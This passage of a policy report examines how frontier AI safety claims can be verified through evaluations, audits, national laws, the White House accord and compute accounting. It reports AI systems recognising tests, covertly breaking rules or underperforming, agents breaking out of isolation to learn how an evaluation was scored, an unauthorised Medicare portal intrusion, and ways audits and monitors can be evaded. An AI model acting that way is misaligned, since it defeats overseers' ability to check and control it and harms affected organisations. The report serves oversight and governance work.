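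But the more of this a developer knows, the easier it is to prepare a model for the test. Baker and colleagues describe a compromise in which the developer can inspect the system that runs the test but not the questions. They also consider existing evaluations of risks and safeguards limited, and running a test on confidential equipment does not make it a better test. Even a perfect test would be of little use if the verifier did not know that a model existed.

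Test results can also mislead because models may recognise the test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked models which came from tests and which from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human baseline. The experiment shows that a model can recognise many tests when asked, but not that it then behaves differently.

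*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a study by the evaluation group Apollo Research and OpenAI, comes closer to that question. It measured how often models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly in a test. After training meant to prevent such actions, the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less common. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use. Newer models have since overtaken those in both studies, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems.

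China's non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 lists models deceiving evaluators among its risks, as Zhao told The Indian Express. *Position* (2026) argues that behavioural assurance, which means judging a model by how it acts, cannot verify the safety claims that governance now requires. That conclusion is too broad, because a model that completes a dangerous task in a test has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test. A test in which the model does not complete the task is much harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, may be hiding it, or may have needed better tools. Rules that let a developer proceed after such a result rely on this weaker evidence.

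### What resists checking

Some promises have no measurable equivalent, most clearly those that depend on intent. California forbids developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Records can show that a statement was false and what the company knew at the time, but a court has to infer whether the company made it in good faith. Negotiators face a similar problem if they want to restrict frontier models built for military purposes. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the use of weapons data in training instead, since a verifier can look for that data. They add that small models, which a rule on large-scale computing would not cover, may be enough for many narrow military tasks.

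Small-scale use of a large model is also difficult to verify. A few people can run one, so there may be no potential whistleblower, and the power it uses can be smaller than a sensor's margin of error. Baker and colleagues see a possible exception if the weights are encrypted and only monitored chips can decrypt them. A verifier might then know about every use, however small, but only if nobody has already copied the weights elsewhere.

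AI in weapons and other mobile devices may remain the hardest to check. Researchers at the Oxford Martin School rated several kinds of agreement by whether states could verify them today and after five years of serious effort. They expect rules on data-centre computing to go from unverifiable to verifiable. They expect verification of AI-enabled weapons to improve only from "very limited" to "limited". An inspector who examined a drone's software might learn how to defeat the drone, and its owner could install different software after the inspection.

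Even a rule that a verifier can check perfectly may not reduce the risk. A company could satisfy all five claims for a model that can help attack power grids if the agreed tests covered only biological weapons. The verifier would be correct to find the company compliant, but the model would still be dangerous. A rule can also change what developers do. If a compute limit leads them to distil a large model into several small ones, compliance may rise while the number of dangerous models grows.

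Baker and colleagues recommend setting conservative thresholds where precise ones are impossible, and reviewing them periodically as knowledge improves. Those reviews need evidence about harm as well as compliance. California plans to publish anonymised annual summaries of critical safety incidents from 2027, which may show whether some kinds of failure become rarer. The summaries will reveal much less about the catastrophes the state's law is mainly meant to prevent, which it defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Such events may be so rare that several years without one would be likely even if the rules had no effect.

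## What an audit of one company can establish

Anyone with an account can try to make a public AI model break its safeguards. An outsider needs the company's cooperation to find out whether it tested the model before release, or which models its staff use internally. In an audit, an outside party with access to non-public information examines one company's claims.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for such audits that borrows from finance, aviation and food safety, where outsiders have long examined confidential records and published their conclusions. This was rare in AI at the end of 2025. Most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users, and the few with more worked under confidential contracts negotiated case by case. Many of its authors belong to organisations that assess AI systems, so they have an interest in more auditing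 as well as experience of it.

### From contract to published report

Suppose a company claims that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities before release. The company and the auditor first agree which models and dates the audit covers and what evidence would count against the claim. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the auditor write down the measures and pass marks before seeing any results, so that nobody can change them afterwards to fit. They also want the auditor to be free to widen the audit, because a company can keep a narrow promise and leave the main risk unexamined.

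The company then gives the auditor access to the agreed models, test logs and release records, and lets the auditor interview staff. To protect its secrets, it may require the auditor to work in its offices or on its laptops. The auditor compares dates, reruns some of the tests and asks staff to explain any differences. If the company withholds evidence without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as other kinds of auditor already do.

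Before publication, the company sees a draft and can correct factual errors. The auditor should record the company's objections but not let the company rewrite the findings. The final report states the audit's scope, anything the auditor left out, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, and how much confidence they deserve. Directors and sometimes regulators receive the full text, while the public may get a version without the confidential passages.

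### What each kind of access reveals

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access, where auditors can only put questions to a system and see its answers, as the minimum for an informative audit. Because the answers come from the system itself, they are direct evidence of how it behaves. The method works for any model design and exposes fewer secrets than stronger access.

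*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues for more than black-box access, partly because a model that fails a dangerous task may still be able to do it. An auditor with white-box access, which includes the weights, can study the model's internal calculations as it answers and look for signs that it recognises a test. The auditor can also fine-tune the model to stop it refusing requests, then measure what it can do. Companies can offer intermediate access, such as the model's written reasoning or a version with the safety filters off.

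An auditor who has a model's complete weights still needs test records, release decisions and interviews to learn whether the company ran the tests it promised or left out bad results. With access to the training systems, the auditor can also see which models the company has built but not announced.

Anthropic first deployed models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 it did not run the filters on its contractors' conversations with the models, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports. A tester with a public account could have found the filters working throughout that period, and studying the models' weights would not have revealed the gap. It would have shown up in internal logs and settings. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report.

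Outside evaluators often have limited access, information and time, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term, so a company and a regulator could interpret it differently.

### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion on very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, which measure how confident readers can be in an auditor's conclusion. A high-level audit could still find that a company's safeguards are poor. The costs below are loose estimates, and the dates for the top two levels assumed heavy investment soon after January 2026.

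| Level | Typical length | Estimated cost | Expected to be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already in January 2026 |
| 2. Moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3. High | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

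At level 1, the auditor tests one system in several versions, with the filters on and off. The auditor also reads a limited set of internal documents and talks to key staff, but takes most of what the company says on trust. This is enough to find dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out, or an obvious conflict between a policy and the documents. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor would not discover a model that the company had chosen not to mention.

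A level 2 audit relies mainly on evidence the auditor gathers directly. Over several months, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's evaluations, reads records of past incidents and release decisions, and interviews staff in different departments. The auditor also checks that the model being examined is the one in use. These checks can expose carelessness or selective reporting of test results. The audit's conclusions still depend on the sample being representative and on the company not actively deceiving the auditor.

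At Level 3, auditors examine the whole company over several years. They have access to the model weights, the training data and internal messages about safety, and they follow major training runs as they happen. They also compare the company's computing records with its declared work to look for hidden runs. Someone other than the company pays them. The main remaining danger is sophisticated deception, for instance through compromised monitoring equipment.

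Level 4 has to withstand a well-funded company or state that takes every opportunity to cheat. Brundage and colleagues call it "treaty-grade" and suggest that cooperation between the United States and China might require it. The computers would produce signed records of the software they were running and keep logs that nobody could alter unnoticed. Several separately chosen teams would inspect buildings without warning and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Whistleblowers could earn rewards for reporting computing power the company had not accounted for. Governments would probably have to take part, because some of the information would concern national security.

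No audit has reached level 4, which Brundage and colleagues judged infeasible in January 2026. They considered level 3 very difficult at best. They counted a 2025 review of Anthropic by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, among the first audits to reach level 1.

### Outside assessments in 2025 and 2026

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether Anthropic's deployed models might act against human intentions and so contribute to a later catastrophe. It put this risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". To review the report, METR received unredacted copies of it and of a draft of Anthropic's internal review. METR also got written answers to its questions and interviewed key employees, so it could judge whether the passages hidden from the public mattered. Anthropic released METR's review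 together with the report.

METR later reviewed all or part of three reports Anthropic published in 2026. For the first, on sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and supplied five passages it had removed from the public version. In the second, Anthropic argued that its models automating research and development posed very little risk of a catastrophe. METR reused the earlier evidence in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* and tried to mark each place where non-public material had influenced its conclusions.

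METR published two versions of its review of the automation argument, one of the text it originally received and one that accounted for changes Anthropic was expected to make. METR (2026) advised readers to refer to the original. Publishing both lets readers see what changed after METR's first review, which would have been hidden if Anthropic had quietly corrected its report first. METR's *Updates* shows that METR reviewed two sections of the third report, Anthropic's August risk report, separately in October and November.

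Government testers have worked on narrower technical questions. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI had early access and later attacked the released version. It found two security flaws that could let an attacker take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless. It then combined them with a way to hijack the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. These details come from OpenAI's own account, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), so OpenAI chose how to describe the flaws, and it presents the partnership as a success.

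The investigation of the Hugging Face incident was broader and much more rushed. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigate. They had two days on site at first and returned twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

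METR's August 2026 report on the investigation describes about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents, of which about 700 joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. Black-box tests could not have established this, because the evidence was in the agents' internal records. But the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, so each of the three investigators would have had to read nearly 4,000 a day to get through them all in six days on site.

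The investigators gave much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than human researchers. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. The broad account of the incident may well be right, but conclusions that rest on details in those messages are less certain than one might expect after six days inside the company.

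### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a longer-term arrangement in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which AI companies would host embedded evaluators. These are outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. They could watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Anthropic committed to the idea, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on September 12 to do the same.

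Anthropic first chose the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for this work and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

Under an October arrangement, six METR employees received Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Access to staff and internal tools is typical of a level 2 audit, but these exclusions keep the arrangement below level 3, where auditors may examine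 anything.

Publication was harder to settle. Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Under the final terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require the removal of information in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the information.

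Only METR has this degree of access. Anthropic's lowest tier is for narrow reviews, such as the nonprofit SecureBio's review of its chemical and biological weapons work, and evaluators at that tier need the company's approval to publish. A middle tier offers more information and freedom to publish. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the scheme to banking supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners in the largest banks. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, since a bank can't choose its regulator or dismiss its examiners.

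OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. The longest engagement described in detail is with Apollo Research, which will have a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo will examine four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for working against their developers.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
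4. Their reasoning would reveal it if they did.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

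The other agreements are narrower. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, another AI research lab, has six weeks to review the company's tests of model behaviour and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

These agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes them as a first step but notes that the evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat, that OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and that none of the four evaluators will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that in many cases the company can approve individual members of the research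 teams. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agreements are only the first phase and that they also support its promises under a voluntary White House accord.

Employees also have to feel safe talking to evaluators. While the contracts were being negotiated, OpenAI fired three staff members for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but employees who fear being fired may tell an evaluator less, and the evaluator may not notice.

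### Where a single audit stops

In all these arrangements, the company decides what the auditor can examine. Suppose it uses 20 versions of its models and one lacks an important safeguard. An auditor who picks five at random has a 25% chance of including that version. If the company picks the five, the chance may be zero, even though the auditor's report on those five could be entirely accurate. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness". It can happen without the company intending it, because the main public product is usually the easiest system to examine and often the best protected.

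The company usually also pays the auditor, and an auditor who hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient. In other fields, rules often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. Few companies develop frontier AI, and a firm that audited only them would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each below 15%, and at least eleven to keep each below 10%. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards payment arrangements that do not depend on the audited company.

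METR avoids part of the problem. METR's *Featured Research* notes that the organization takes no payment for its assessments, and donors and other funders committed around $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026. But companies still give it access to their models and the tokens to run them, and it can't assess a company that stops inviting it. METR therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with companies.

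An audit also describes the company as it was when the auditor looked. If the company later relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool, the auditor's conclusions may no longer hold. Brundage and colleagues would therefore attach conditions to each conclusion, such as the model version and safety settings it applies to, and withdraw it when those change. Auditors might review a company's management once or twice a year, examine each major release, and monitor settings automatically. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new review.

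Even a thorough audit of one company leaves its competitors unexamined. Under Anthropic's policy, some delays depend on how capable and how safe other developers' models are, which auditors at Anthropic can't determine. An auditor can work with several companies, as METR did in the pilot behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month. But all four had volunteered, and a developer with something to hide could have stayed out.

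An auditor cannot easily account for computing power the company leaves off its list. If the company has rented extra chips under another firm's name, the cloud provider has the evidence, and an auditor hired by the AI company has no right to ask for it.

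## What national regulators can check across many companies

Unlike an auditor hired by one company, a government can ask every developer within its authority the same questions and penalise those that refuse to answer. Several governments have passed laws on frontier AI, but most of these laws still rely heavily on what developers report about themselves.

### Why ten sound audits are not enough

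Suppose a country has ten frontier developers, and each passes an audit that leaves a 5% chance of a serious undiscovered breach. If these chances are independent, the government still faces a probability of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, that at least one developer has such a breach.

This calculation assumes that the ten audits measured the same thing. Under a law that Illinois passed in July 2026, each large developer writes its own safety framework, including the thresholds at which it considers a capability dangerous, and an auditor examines whether the developer followed it. Suppose company A adds safeguards once a model completes 20% of a set of hacking tasks, and company B waits until 60%. Without adding safeguards, B could release a model that scores 50% and pass its audit, while A would break its own rule by releasing one that scores 25%. Someone who compared only the audit results would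 think B was the safer company.

Illinois requires audits only of companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a well-funded start-up with no sales could train a model as large as its rivals' without being audited. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and require further legislation.

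Other problems can be seen only by comparing companies. Ten developers might each see one unexplained attempt by a model to evade its monitoring and dismiss it as a fluke, but a regulator with all ten reports would see a pattern. A criminal can also divide a task between two companies' models so that neither company's logs show the whole plan.

Separate audits also do not relieve the competitive pressure that Anthropic cited when it loosened its policy. A legal minimum for all companies would put cautious ones at less of a disadvantage, provided the regulator can tell whether their competitors meet it.

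### What officials can see under each law

The main laws differ most in whether officials can look for themselves or have to rely on reports.

| Jurisdiction | Who must report | What officials can examine | Training | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Documents, the model and its source code | Records of methods, data and compute | Largely outside the law before release |
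| California | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties for large companies | Mainly company reports | Only what the company reports | Summaries of the company's own risk assessments |
| New York, from January 2027 | Much the same developers as in California | Mainly company reports | Only what the company reports | Similar approach to California |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Much the same developers as in California | Company reports and, from 2028, redacted audit reports | Indirectly, through the auditor | Regular risk summaries, and the auditor's review |
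| China | Companies that offer generative AI to the public on the mainland | Security assessments, training data and algorithms | Yes, for models behind a public service | Largely outside the rules without a public service |

The European Commission has the broadest powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand a provider's technical documents, which must describe the model's training process, data and compute. If the documents are insufficient, or if officials are investigating a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can ask for access to the source code. It can then tell the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market.

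Providers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, so officials may hear of a large training run before it ends. But the AI Act applies to models that companies place on the EU market and largely exempts earlier research and development. So a developer may be able to use a new model internally for months before the Commission can examine it.

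In the United States, the states have done most of the legislating. Governor Gavin Newsom described California's SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and two states have since followed it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the Illinois law closely tracks the definitions, thresholds and structure of California's law and New York's amended RAISE Act. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the same laws as part of an "emerging patchwork". Both descriptions are fair, because the three laws cover nearly the same developers but set different deadlines and differ on whether anyone should check the reports.

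California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents (Goodwin, 2025). Developers have 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours in New York and Illinois. California has also passed laws creating a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). This may help a developer or regulator find a competent auditor, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to hire one.

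From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require large developers to retain an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins (2026) found no such duty in California or New York law. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from transparency to verification. The auditor may see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act, and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit.

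Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. However, the company chooses and pays the auditor. The Act also doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the rule would exclude a firm with business ties like Accenture's to Anthropic.

State officials see less than the auditor. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company sends them a redacted copy. Even if they ask for the full report, the company may remove trade secrets and passages that could harm security. It must describe and justify the redactions in the published version as far as it safely can. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company also sends officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The Act does not give officials the power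 to test those unreleased models themselves.

Larger penalties also reduce how much checking a regulator needs to do. EU fines can reach the higher of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The Illinois maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Suppose a company with $20 billion in revenue could gain $10 million by skipping a safety test, and would lose that gain and pay a fine if caught. Under the earlier condition for deterrence, p ≥ g/(g + c), a $1 million fine works only if the chance of detection is at least 10/11, or 91%. With the maximum EU fine of $600 million, a 1.6% chance would be enough. The chance needed in Illinois would be lower in practice, because the company might also lose customers or face penalties for several violations. But only the attorney general can sue for violations of the Illinois Act, and Wilson Sonsini notes that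 New York also rules out private lawsuits.

China's binding rules apply when a company offers generative AI to the public on the mainland. Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that some services must go through filing procedures and security assessments before launch, and that duties on content, user protection and labelling continue afterwards. Regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, which lets them examine training more closely than officials in any of the three American states can. They have less power over a company that only publishes a model's weights, because that may not count as providing a service. The same reasoning suggests that the rules would not cover a model a company keeps for its own use.

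China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 covers more of the development process. The national cybersecurity standards committee that issued it asks developers to validate safety during training, and lists among the risks models that improve themselves or break out of test environments. But the framework is not binding, and it gives outside evaluators no enforceable right to stay in a laboratory while developers train a model. In July 2026 the committee also issued a practice guide on deploying AI agents, and in September it began consulting on another about developing them. Neither is a mandatory standard. China can therefore enforce its rules on public services, but developers can choose whether to follow its advice on the newest risks.

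### The White House accord

The United States has no comparable federal law. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary program for the government to examine frontier models before release. On September 29, he and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which describes four layers of controls and audits.

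Companies would use internal controls, the layer closest to the technology, to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. They would look for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and for attempts by the model to enter computer systems in unintended ways. The controls would apply during training as well as deployment, so they would start earlier than most of the state reporting duties. But the accord sets no minimum standard for the sensitivity of the monitoring or for a company's response to an alarm.

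An internal team would then check whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find. Outsiders could confirm that a company has such a team, but not that managers listen to it. Many developers already had safety teams, as Crowell & Moring notes, so this layer may change little.

The independent external auditor or evaluator is the layer that comes closest to verification. According to National Law Review, the accord doesn't define independence, set qualifications or methods, or require companies to publish the results. It also doesn't name a federal agency to supervise compliance. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor, keep the report private and announce that it had passed.

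An independent committee of the company's board would receive the reports from the internal team and the external auditor, and make sure the company fixes any problems. This could matter when managers want to release a model despite a bad test result, since directors can overrule them. But the accord doesn't require the committee to take any specific action, such as delaying a release, when an auditor finds a serious fault.

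The wording makes even these broad measures hard to enforce. The companies wrote that "we believe each company should implement" the four layers, and used "will" only when they promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* objects to "believe" and "should" because nobody can prove such a statement false. A company could implement none of the four layers without contradicting the accord, because it could still believe that it should. The article's writer was part of a team that negotiated agreements for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, and the law requires those agreements to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable.

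The companies made more definite commitments on December 3, when they met members of the administration's AI task force. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for implementing internal controls by December 31, 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The fourth layer remained less definite, because each company only "will aim to" have its board committee meet by that date to review compliance. Outsiders can check whether a company hired an auditor on time, but they will learn what the auditor found only if the company publishes it, which the announced milestones do not require.

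### The case for voluntary commitments

The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The best argument for this approach is speed, because if the companies meet their December deadline, they will have external auditors a year before Illinois requires any. Congress has moved more slowly. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier congressional task force (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

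National Law Review suggests that a flexible requirement for effective controls and independent tests could also remain useful longer than a regulation specifying how companies must build their models, and let the people who understand the systems choose the technical methods. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented the accord as a start, and its text says it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time". Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes many of the accord's principles.

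Trump called the accord "morally binding". Critics reply that moral pressure does little to change commercial incentives. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that reducing the harms requires legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. The accord has only six signatories, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) mentions doubts about whether the accord's controls would reach the wider industry.

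The companies' plan to write standards together also carries a legal risk. Crowell & Moring warns of antitrust problems, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. If a regulator imposed the standards, competitors would not have to agree on them.

Existing laws might give the commitments some force. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for potentially unfair or deceptive practices, and a federal task force is considering whether current liability laws can hold developers responsible for wrongdoing. A company that announced an audit but never did it might face a claim that it deceived the public. Prosecutors would find this easier to show for the December promises, which set dates, than for the original accord.

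The accord is useful mainly as a quick way to get auditors into companies and learn what the auditors can do. It gives the government no independent evidence of compliance, and a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could decline to sign.

### The Medicare portal and the limits of self-reporting

In June 2026, an OpenAI system gained unauthorised access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered the access in August and notified the Australian government on September 10, at least 72 days after the access occurred. OpenAI took at least 32 days to discover it and at least another 10 to report it.

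A 72-hour deadline would have brought the notice forward to September 3 at the latest. It would not have shortened the time before discovery, because in Illinois the period starts only when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. California's 15-day deadline might have made no difference, because OpenAI's notice would have met it if the company discovered the access on or after August 26.

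The state laws would probably not have required a report. In Illinois, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Unauthorised access counts only if it involves the model's own weights and causes death or bodily injury. The other categories are harm from a catastrophic risk and cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases that risk, except in a test designed to elicit deception. An intrusion into a health portal that injured nobody would usually fit none of these categories.

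A country affected by a reportable incident might still not receive the report. Illinois officials can pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but the Act doesn't mention foreign governments. The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader and can include infringements of fundamental rights, but providers report to EU and national authorities within the bloc. Australia would need its own reporting law or an arrangement with these regulators.

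Self-reporting partly worked in the Medicare case, because OpenAI found the access and disclosed it. But a country that relies on such disclosures learns only about incidents that companies notice. This can make careful companies look worse than careless ones. Suppose company A has 10 incidents and detects 80% of them, while company B has 20 and detects 20%. A reports eight and B reports four, although B had twice as many incidents. Regulators could compare companies' ability to detect incidents by having auditors stage harmless intrusions and record how long each company takes to notice.

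### Making company audits comparable

Illinois already requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format, so that others can verify claims about models more easily. The format makes the summaries easier to collect, but a regulator can compare them only if companies report the same quantities.

Suppose one company's model completes 12% of a set of hacking tasks with one attempt at each, and another's completes 40% with ten attempts at each. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, the second model's rate for a single attempt is only about 5%, so the model with the higher reported score is the weaker one. A common reporting format would therefore have to include the test conditions as well as the score.

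Regulators also need some assurance that auditors apply the same standards. Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" and experience working with experts in frontier-model safety, but it does not license them. An accreditation body could examine auditors' methods, occasionally have two auditors review the same company, and withdraw approval from those that repeatedly miss serious faults. California's validation process may develop into this kind of accreditation. However, few people have the necessary skills, so strict early requirements could leave too few auditors.

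A shared incident register would have to cover less serious events than the state laws do, including near misses and intrusions that injured nobody. Illinois will publish its first anonymised summary of critical safety incidents by January 1, 2029, and exempts the original reports from freedom-of-information requests. Confidentiality may make companies more willing to report, but annual totals won't help another developer fix a fault quickly. Regulators could send urgent technical warnings to other companies without naming the one that reported the problem. A lower reporting threshold would produce more trivial reports, so regulators would need enough staff to sort through them.

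If countries recognized each other's audits, companies would avoid repeated examinations and small countries could use the results. Illinois lets a developer comply with a designated federal rule instead of the state's law if the federal rule is at least as demanding, including on independent audits. The White House accord could hardly qualify, because it doesn't require anyone to be audited. The Illinois provision also doesn't cover the laws of other states or countries, so a developer evaluated by the European Commission would still need an Illinois audit. Recognition could let companies choose the country with the most lenient auditors, so governments would first have to agree on accreditation and reporting formats.

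These measures would help regulators learn more about developers they have already identified. From January 2027, Illinois will require large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, with a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file. A company that files nothing will pay only if officials discover that it has trained such a model, and to discover that, they need evidence about its computing from a source other than the company.

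## Accounting for the use of known AI chips

When a company rents chips, its cloud provider has records that officials can request. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 study of how cloud providers could support regulation, providers already hold most of the non-confidential information that would show how much compute a customer used and whether it went to large-scale training or to inference. When a developer owns its chips, no outside company keeps such records, so a verifier has to reconstruct what the chips did.

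The main method is compute accounting, in which the verifier checks whether the declared uses add up to all the work that a known set of chips could have done. Baker and colleagues propose using it to show that nobody used a known data centre for undeclared large-scale work. The verifier only has to show that the declared uses left too little capacity for such work, without having to detect it directly.

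### Balancing the account

The accounting has five steps:

1. Count the chips and record their types.
2. Estimate the work they could have done in the period.
3. List the declared uses and the work each one took.
4. Compare the two totals.
5. Investigate the remainder.

The second step uses the same arithmetic as the hardware estimate for a single training run, but applies it to every chip for the whole period:

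capacity = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

For 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, achieving 40% of it (their utilisation) for 30 days (2,592,000 seconds), the capacity is

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04×10²⁶ FLOP.

In one month, this company could do about as much computing as California's threshold for a frontier model.

The verifier can also account for the chips' use in chip-hours, the unit cloud companies normally bill in. The 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. Suppose the company declares 40 million for training, 20 million for serving customers and 8.4 million for research. That leaves 3.6 million, or 5%, unexplained.

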